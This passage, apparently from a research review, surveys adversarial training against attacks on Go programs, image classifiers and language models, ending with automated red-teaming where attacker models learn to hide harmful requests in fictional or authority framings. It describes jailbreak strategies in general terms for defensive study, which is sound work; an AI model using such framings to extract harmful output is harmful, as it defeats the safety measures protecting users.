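| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
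| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training and different starting points, so the rising numbers don't mean that KataGo became weaker. The December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% once KataGo had trained on its positions. But Tseng and colleagues then produced the May 2024 attacker by training an older one for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with more than 41,000 GPU-days for KataGo's own training.

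They also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions makes that recapture illegal, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

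Tseng and colleagues next ran a more systematic arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The attacker was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games. The rest were self-play, to preserve KataGo's skill at ordinary Go.

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight of the attackers it had faced since the first round, as long as it searched a little. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped. Tseng and colleagues then tested it with three new attackers that it had never trained against:

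| Attacker | Starting point | Computation, as a share of the defended KataGo's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the sequence | eighth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" attacker | early version of the original attacker | under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" attacker | original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The defence made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The atari attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that level. However, the ninth attacker won most of its games against the defended program with the same number of visits. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the atari and stall attackers, KataGo would have looked nearly safe at that level.

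The researchers could not predict which attackers would succeed against deeper search. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. The fact that an attacker has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence that a learner is safe.

The defended KataGo also became worse at ordinary Go. The undefended version beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

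### Many attackers with one strategy

All nine attackers in the sequence used cyclic groups, but they differed in where they built the ring, how large it was, and what they put inside it. One built a very large group in the middle, while the last made a tiny diamond. Human players see these as versions of one trick, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat each one more or less separately.

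The training procedure did little to make the attackers more varied, because each one started from its predecessor and stopped exploring once it had something that worked. AlphaStar instead reset its exploiters to their starting parameters. But a fresh start does not ensure a new strategy. The gift attacker and the atari attacker both started from the same early network, before it had learned the cyclic attack. The gift attacker found a new kind of weakness, while the atari attacker again used rings.

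KataGo's developer described how much the ring can vary in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go study posted on the forum LessWrong. The ring may enclose a large protected space, a small one or none. It may be solid or loosely connected. The stones inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group, making itself safe, or both. Those four features allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, before counting sizes and liberties. The developer expects each attacker to find and exploit one or two of these situations, more or less by chance. At that rate, nine attackers would cover at most 18 of the 54.

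Similar races between groups are common in Go, and KataGo handles most of them well. But rings are rare in self-play, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns from other races does not carry over well enough.

How many adversaries a learner needs therefore depends on how widely it generalizes. One attacker would have been enough to fix this weakness if KataGo had learned the general lesson from its first few rings. It learned narrow lessons instead, so nine attackers were too few even for a single strategy, and it learned nothing from them about gifts. A learner can need far more variety than a human would expect from counting strategies.

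The attackers in the nine rounds came one at a time and resembled one another, so the rounds do not test whether a varied population would have worked. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might succeed, since defending against each attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defence used 282 GPU-days and the attackers used 5,114. The obstacle is the compute needed to find new attacks, so they recommend developing ways to produce varied attacks with less of it. They also suggest policy-space response oracles, and defences that keep learning while the program is in use.

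Another possible explanation was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board and might have trouble following a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached professional strength, but a cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, though that attacker had more training in total than the program it beat. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

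Several Go programs from other teams, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, share the weakness. Even programs built by separate teams can have the same weakness if they are trained in much the same way, so a population whose members differ only in their random seeds may share one too.

KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure resistance to a trained attacker. The 2024 result gives no reason to expect the new design alone to fix the problem.

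### Growing histories of opponents

Keeping old opponents is an easy way to build a population. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and edited the programs, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones. In each round, the search looked for a program that could beat the winners of earlier rounds.

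They first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96% of the human-written ones. But each evolved program beat or tied only 28% on average, so most had learned mainly to beat one opponent.

Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human programs. The share of human programs that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when each new program faced only the previous winner. Including more past winners as opponents had a clearer effect in reducing cycling. With up to ten past winners, there were 77% fewer trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

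Training against a changing opponent seems to have made the programs more general, while the history of earlier opponents kept them from cycling through the same strategies. Later rounds also started from the earlier winners, so some of the improvement may simply come from a longer search.

Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved programs against held-out human programs, but they did not freeze a final winner and evolve a fresh opponent against it. Their single-round experiment suggests that such an attack might often work, since a short search usually found a program that could beat a fixed one.

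The programs from the 96 runs also became more alike in how they fared against each opponent, although their code stayed as varied as before. A population built from separate runs could therefore contain programs with very different code but much the same strengths and weaknesses. Variety did help within each search. The algorithm kept the best program of each behavioural type, and it found weaker programs when Kumar and colleagues removed that feature.

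### Self-play without a population

A single, better-trained policy may provide some of the benefits of a population. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Vinitsky, who led the 2020 study of adversarial populations, is a co-author.

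In these games a computer can work out the exact best response to any policy in under two minutes, so a low exploitability score cannot come from a weak attacker. Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings and found that policy-space response oracles and a method based on fictitious play did no better than ordinary self-play with algorithms such as PPO.

Plain self-play can cycle in these games and produce maximally exploitable policies. The successful versions limited the size of each update and rewarded the policy for keeping its choices random, often more strongly than is usual in other problems. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that self-play did badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly.

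A single network can succeed here because it chooses at random among a few distinct moves. If a player remembers everything it has seen and done, random choices at each turn can reproduce any mixture of complete strategies, which the usual adversary in robot control cannot do.

These results count against the idea that a learner always needs a population to escape cycles. They are less relevant to Go, where the main difficulty is that self-play rarely produces the positions in which the learner fails. More randomness might lead a program into a few more rings, but it would still need to encounter enough of them to learn how to escape.

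## Attacks from several models and of several kinds in image classification

Researchers can vary the number, strength and type of attacks much more freely in image classification than in Go, because an attack on an image classifier takes a few calculations, while an attacker for a Go program can take hundreds of GPU-days to train. The word "ensemble" causes some confusion in this field because it can refer to several networks that supply attacks for training one classifier, several classifiers that vote on each picture, or several types of attack.

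### Single-step and multi-step attacks

A classifier gives a score to each possible label for a picture, and its loss measures how far those scores are from the right answer. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how quickly. If the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε, the quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method:

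$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. The attack brightens each pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and darkens it by ε where the gradient is negative. This is a single-step attack because it computes the gradient once and treats the slope as constant up to the limit.

A multi-step attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the altered picture, and repeats, pulling back any pixel that has passed the limit. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which usually starts from a random point.

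Neither attack has a policy to train, because the computer works out a new disturbance for each picture and each version of the classifier. Undertrained adversaries, a constant worry in robot control, are therefore not a problem here, but a weak method of attack still is.

An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can compute an attack against that classifier directly. This is called a white-box attack, and it corresponds to a fresh adversary. An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can compute an attack on a different network and hope that it transfers, which corresponds to a held-out adversary.

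### How a classifier can weaken its own adversary

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks. The attack was a variant that pushes each picture towards the label with the lowest score, and it could change each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

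After this training, white-box single-step attacks made the network misclassify 26.6% of pictures, compared with 69.6% for the same design with ordinary training. But attacks computed on a different, undefended network made it misclassify 36.3%. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have missed changes to the pictures that would have fooled the network.

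Training on single-step attacks can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no small disturbance fools it. It can also develop what researchers call gradient masking, where the loss becomes so bumpy around each picture that the gradient points in a useless direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 16 levels would fool the network, but the loss dips slightly over the first level or two. An attack that follows the gradient will then darken the pixel instead.

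Several measurements pointed to gradient masking. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack did, and after adversarial training it produced only 7%. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against an undefended network, which misclassified 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

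One test added a small random step before the single gradient step, which raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the problem to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. The problem arises because the adversary here is a formula applied to the learner's own gradient, so each update to the learner also changes the adversary.

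### Attacks taken from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training breaks this link by taking some of the attacks from other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. Half the images in each training batch were attacked versions. For each batch, the attacks came from either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, chosen at random.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested each classifier with 20 transferred attacks from networks that had played no part in its training. The figures are the percentages of pictures misclassified:

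| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Attacks on itself only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
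| Inception ResNet v2 | Attacks on itself only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Training on attacks from two fixed networks cut the worst transferred error by about seven percentage points on both designs. Adding a third network hardly lowered it further and made the white-box result much worse, because attacks on the network being trained now made up a quarter of the batches instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the variety of attacks helped only marginally, if at all, and that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the network being trained.

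Their smaller experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, support this. For one design, training against a single fixed network of the same type cut the worst transferred error from 10.8% to 6.6%, and training against three fixed networks, each of a different design, cut it to 6.5%. For another design, one fixed network cut the error from 8.9% to 6.8%, but three cut it only to 8.8%. If variety were what mattered, the three should have done clearly better.

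The method did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. When an attack began with a random step or took several gradient steps, networks trained with the method misclassified well over half the pictures, about as many as the network trained only on attacks against itself.

A theorem also shows that a classifier that resists its training attacks has bounded error on a new transferred attack, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average than those in training. The bound depends on the average difference between the training attacks and the new one, so adding more sources tightens it only if their attacks resemble the new one.

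In a 2017 competition, average and worst-case results differed widely. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over the submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the final entries built on it. The winner of the final also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another team's defence, which randomly altered each picture before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

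### One strong adversary

Gradient masking has another remedy, which is to make the single adversary stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on PGD attacks with seven steps. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and let the adversary change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. These figures are the percentages classified correctly under white-box attack:

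| Training | Unaltered pictures | Single-step attack | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Single-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained on single-step attacks did better on pictures altered by that attack than on unaltered ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that the attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them. The same network got every picture wrong when the attack took seven steps. The network trained on the seven-step attack classified almost half of the pictures correctly, even when the attack took 20 steps.

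They also tested how much restarting PGD would help. From 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, PGD reached nearly the same loss almost every time, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations it found were very different, often nearly at right angles to one another. So an image has many distinct attacks that do about equal damage, and training against many PGD adversaries would add little to training against one. During training they ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start.

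Within a fixed set of disturbances, then, the adversaries' strength mattered more than their number. This fits the theorem of Dong and colleagues that the worst of many adversaries does no more damage than the worst single one. Mądry and colleagues similarly describe training against several adversaries as a more thorough search for the worst disturbance. If one adversary already comes close to finding that disturbance, adding others can improve the search only slightly.

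Neither paper compares ensemble and multi-step training on the same images with the same perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably defeats ensemble-trained networks in white-box tests, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which these networks often withstood one family of transferred attacks better than networks trained on multi-step attacks. A designer who can keep the parameters secret might reasonably prefer ensemble-trained networks.

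Training against stronger attacks also takes more computation. Seven-step training needs seven gradient calculations per picture to find the attack and one to update the network, about four times as many as single-step training. Using attacks on fixed networks can take less computation than either, because the designer can compute them once in advance. The network being trained must also be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD attacks, some ended up giving every picture the same label.

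### Classifiers that vote

An ensemble defence relies on variety in the classifier. Several networks classify each image, and the system averages their scores or takes a majority vote. If a perturbation fools one network but not the others, the combined answer should still be correct.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) gives a geometric reason why an ensemble of networks may be harder to attack than a single network. For one network, half of all directions in which a picture can change lower the score of the correct label. If *n* networks have unrelated gradients, about 1/2ⁿ of directions lower that score in all of them, or one in eight for three networks. Training the networks to have gradients that point away from each other can shrink this share further.

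But an attacker can deliberately choose a direction that lowers several networks' scores at once. If three networks have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, moving against the sum of the gradients lowers each score 58% as fast as attacking that network alone. With *n* such networks, the attacker has to move √*n* times as far for the same effect, so ten networks require a disturbance only about three times as large.

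Adam and Speciel also warn that an ensemble can score well on diversity without being robust. Suppose an ensemble has one network per label, and each network always outputs its own label. No attack can fool all of them, since one is always right, but the ensemble is useless. Conversely, three copies of one adversarially trained network have no diversity but could well be more robust than three varied networks with ordinary training.

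Published ensembles did badly once someone attacked them properly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences, three of which were ensembles. One, by Pang and colleagues, trained its networks to agree on the correct label but to differ in how they scored the wrong ones. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new tests used the same limit and mostly the same kind of attack:

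| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally tested, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The original evaluation had used many attacks, but three of the main ones were nearly the same method, and none had run for long enough. Most of the drop came from running one familiar attack, PGD, properly. Variety did help with the last few pictures, which resisted PGD but not an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and works back towards the original.

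In another ensemble, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the picture, and the answers together formed a code for the label. Its reported accuracy of 57% fell to under 5% in later tests. The original tests had already given reason for doubt, since the system still got nearly 40% right when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. The cause was an unstable calculation that hid the gradient, another case of gradient masking.

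The remaining ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Running PGD on the average of their outputs reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%, even though the attack's objective didn't quite match a majority vote.

Some form of diversity in ensembles may help, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues do not say otherwise, but the kind used in these three defenses had not been shown to help.

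### Several types of disturbance

Every adversary so far has had an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel and so allows faint noise over the whole picture. An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes, so the adversary can alter a few pixels a great deal. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Other adversaries can rotate or shift the picture.

With *n* types, let *S*ₖ be the set of disturbances of type *k*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers with two objectives. One minimizes the average loss over the types:

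$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The other minimizes the loss from whichever type is worst for each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The average version trains on the pictures produced by every type of attack, and the worst-case version trains only on the attacked picture with the highest loss.

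Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. Their example has two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak, noisy features are each very slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 weak features that each average 0.02 times the label, an ℓ∞ adversary that can change every feature by 0.04 can reverse the correlation of all the weak features while barely changing the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary with a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it can change the sum of the weak ones, typically about 200, by at most 2. A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ adversary by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 adversary by relying on the weak ones, but no classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

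Real pictures are less extreme. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier gets right under every type of attack. On CIFAR-10, with fairly small limits, the results were as follows:

| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
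| Both, worst case | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on both attack types gave the best union accuracy, though it was still below the 66.2% that would be possible if robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to the other. Training on ℓ1 alone did surprisingly well, reaching 53.1%, more than three times the figure for ℓ∞ alone.

Gradient masking occurred again on MNIST. The networks learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, which stops faint noise but also flattens the loss, so gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks have no gradient to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients still worked, and the best network classified about 52% of images correctly under all three attack types.

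### Merging the adversaries into one

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate adversaries with a single one that combines ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. At each iteration, their multi steepest descent (MSD) method computes a step of each type from the current image and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A separate ℓ1 adversary can take only ℓ1 steps, even when an ℓ∞ step would raise the loss more.

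On CIFAR-10, with larger limits and three types of attack, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. The best network trained on a single type reached 27.5%. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, but worst-case training (42.1%) beat average training (34.9%). Maini and colleagues attribute such changes in ranking to poor optimization. Training with separate adversaries was also hard to tune. Only about 10% of the settings tried for worst-case training on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%.

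This is close to the comparison that robot control lacks, because the single adversary and the three separate ones used the same types of disturbance, and the classifiers faced the same tests. The training limits differed, since Maini and colleagues changed one limit for each set of pictures to get better results from the separate adversaries, but training against the single adversary still worked better. Variety in the disturbances clearly mattered, because training on one type left large gaps in robustness, but it did not require a population of adversaries.

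The merged adversary, MSD, did better without using more computation. Tramèr and Boneh note that the computation needed for separate adversaries grows in proportion to the number of attack types. On CIFAR-10, the three separate adversaries took 140 gradient steps per image in total, while MSD took 50 but also had to compare three candidates at each step.

Union accuracy does not measure robustness to adversaries that mix attack types. Tramèr and Boneh tested an adversary that could combine, for example, a half-strength rotation with half-strength noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both rotation and noise classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one of the two, and 56.0% when it could combine them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

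### Disturbances that were missing from training

Kang and colleagues used six unseen types of attack, including adversarial fog and snow, warping, and changes to the compressed form of the image. They scored each classifier so that 100 means roughly as robust as a network trained on the attack in question:

| Training | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on six unseen types |
|---|---|---|
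| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best limit | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training against one type of attack gave some protection against the others. But beyond a certain point, a stronger ℓ∞ adversary made the classifier worse on unseen types, even though strength helps against the disturbances the designer has chosen. The type of attack used in training mattered more than its strength, since ℓ2 training beat every version of ℓ∞ training. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more attacks did not easily improve robustness to unseen ones.

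Maini and colleagues found a similar result. On CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary blur, noise and compression, the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for MSD and 76.8% for average training, which both use three types of attack. Most of that gap already existed on clean pictures. All three networks kept about 91% of their clean accuracy, so training on three types of attack gave no more protection against these corruptions than training on one.

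An unseen attack type is easier to resist if it lies between types in the training set. ℓ2 lies between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but fog and rotation don't lie between any of these three. When Maini and colleagues left ℓ2 attacks out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy against an ℓ2 PGD attack fell by only two percentage points. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes later work in which Croce and Hein saved computation by training only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks to get robustness to ℓ2 as well.

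### Where the problem stood in 2025 and 2026

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) confirmed that training on one type of attack can make a classifier less robust to others. It started from a network already robust to ℓ∞ attacks, trained it further on one type of attack at a time, and measured the change in accuracy against each of the others. The losses outweighed the gains. Training on pixel noise helped against most natural-looking changes, but training on most natural-looking changes reduced resistance to pixel noise. Adding adversaries for variety may therefore reduce robustness that the classifier already had.

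Union accuracy has continued to rise in small steps, through changes to the learner as well as the attacks. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method, and reports the best union accuracy to date at two sets of limits. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several specialised sub-networks and a router that chooses among them for each picture. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-category version of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD.

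Tramèr and Boneh had suggested a simple router in 2019. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a system could send pictures with black corners to a rotation-trained network and all others to a noise-trained one. The networks they trained did not learn this solution. Routing again combines several networks, so it must be tested with attacks on the whole system, including the router.

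Worst-case results remain very poor with a wider choice of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark of 16 classifiers, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* proposes updating a trained classifier each time a new type of attack appears, rather than trying to prepare for every type in advance. A penalty during training is meant to preserve the classifier's resistance to earlier types. The classifier stays exposed to each new attack until someone notices the attack and retrains the classifier.

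## Why trained attacker models converge on a few strategies

Developers often train one language model to write attacks on another. This training usually makes the attacks more successful but also more alike, so the model learning to resist them may train on thousands of prompts that use only a few strategies.

### Attacker, target and judge

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set up the loop that later work on automated red-teaming builds on:

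1. An attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge scores the reply. In this case, it was a classifier trained to recognise offensive text.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also Gopher. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That gave more than 18,000 failures to study.

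Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the judge's score. The most successful version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it had converged on one kind of hypothetical question that worked.

This happened even though training penalised the attacker for moving away from its original behaviour. The 40% result came with the weakest of the three penalties tested. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers, and about as likely to succeed.

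### How a success-only reward leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker uses strategy *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the strategy succeeds with probability *sᵢ*. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the expected reward is

$$\sum_i p_i s_i$$

The attacker's expected reward is highest when it always uses the strategy with the largest *sᵢ*. If two strategies tie for the largest, any mixture of them earns the same, so the reward does not favor keeping both.

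A second problem is that the attacker gets the same reward for the hundredth copy of a successful attack as for the first, so it has no incentive to look for new ones (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*).

The penalty that Perez and colleagues used counteracts this, but only in part. If the attacker originally used strategy *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and the penalty has weight β, the best probabilities are

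$$p_i\;\propto\;q_i\,e^{s_i/\beta}$$

If two strategies start out equally common and succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the better one ends up making up 73% of the attacks when β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.01. A large β preserves variety by keeping the attacker close to its untrained behaviour, but that behaviour may seldom succeed. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β and found none that gave both variety and success.

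Several recent attackers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for one goal, and the algorithm compares them with each other. Each attack gets an advantage, which determines whether the update makes it more or less likely:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the attack's reward, *r̄* is the group's mean reward and σᵣ is its standard deviation.

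Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks, four that wrap the request in a story and four that claim official authority. Three of the stories and one of the authority claims succeed. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The stories total +2 and the authority claims −2. The update makes authority claims rarer, even though they work a quarter of the time.

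The pressure toward stories increases as they become more common. When almost every attack is a story, the mean reward is close to 0.75 and the standard deviation is close to 0.43. An authority claim then has an average advantage of about −1.2, compared with −0.5 at the start. If stories later succeed every time, all rewards in a group of only stories are equal, so every advantage is zero and the attacker gets no signal to try anything else.

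### AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to co-train an attacker and a learner. The learner was the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was either the same model or its 14-billion-parameter version. The attacker trained alone first, because a learner that starts against a weak attacker wins too easily to learn much. The two then took turns training, switching every ten steps, for up to 500 steps.

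Another model, GPT-4.1, acted as the judge. The attacker's main reward depended on how fully the learner's reply met a harmful goal. The attacker also earned a smaller reward for writing a coherent prompt that kept to the goal and followed the strategy in its instructions. Half of the learner's training requests were harmless, and the learner earned a reward for answering these helpfully. Without them, it could have done well by refusing everything.

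Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their learners with one from AdvGame, a rival co-training method that used a 7B attacker. The figures are the percentages of prompts that drew a harmful reply:

| Learner | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
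| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |

The learner trained against the 14B attacker matched AdvGame's learner on HarmBench but did much worse on DAN, a set of older jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) that people wrote and shared. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one nearly halved the HarmBench figure but barely changed the DAN figure.

During training, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may explain the weakness on DAN. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training the same learner against a more varied attacker of similar strength.

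The gap on DAN is probably not due to chance, since three shorter repeat runs averaged 22.9% with a standard deviation of 5.8. But AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, and its learner may be more cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the AdvGame learner answered 81.2% and the AdvGRPO learner answered 93.6%. On a second set of harmless requests, though, the AdvGame learner was less cautious than the AdvGRPO learner.

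### Different words, same strategy

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried to restore variety in the attacker's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The model draws each token from a probability distribution. The distribution's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice is, fell as the attacker trained.

They tested two remedies. One added a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where an attack usually sets out its approach. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each update so that changes that raise entropy balance changes that lower it. The three attackers in this test trained alone against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, so the experiment did not involve co-training. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per goal:

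| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher means more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the attacks share. Embedding distance measures how far apart the attacks' embeddings are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

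The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points. Raising the bonus by half made the attacker's text incoherent. OPEFO changed little.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks. With no remedy or with OPEFO, the attacker nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, it also used screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but every sample still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

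With ten genres, ten narrators and ten opening lines, an attacker can write 1,000 different prompts that all use one strategy. Most pairs would share few word sequences, so Self-BLEU would indicate high variety. Embeddings are less sensitive to wording, but they reflect subject matter as well as strategy, so a spy story and a hospital drama may get very different embeddings even though both hide the request in the same way.

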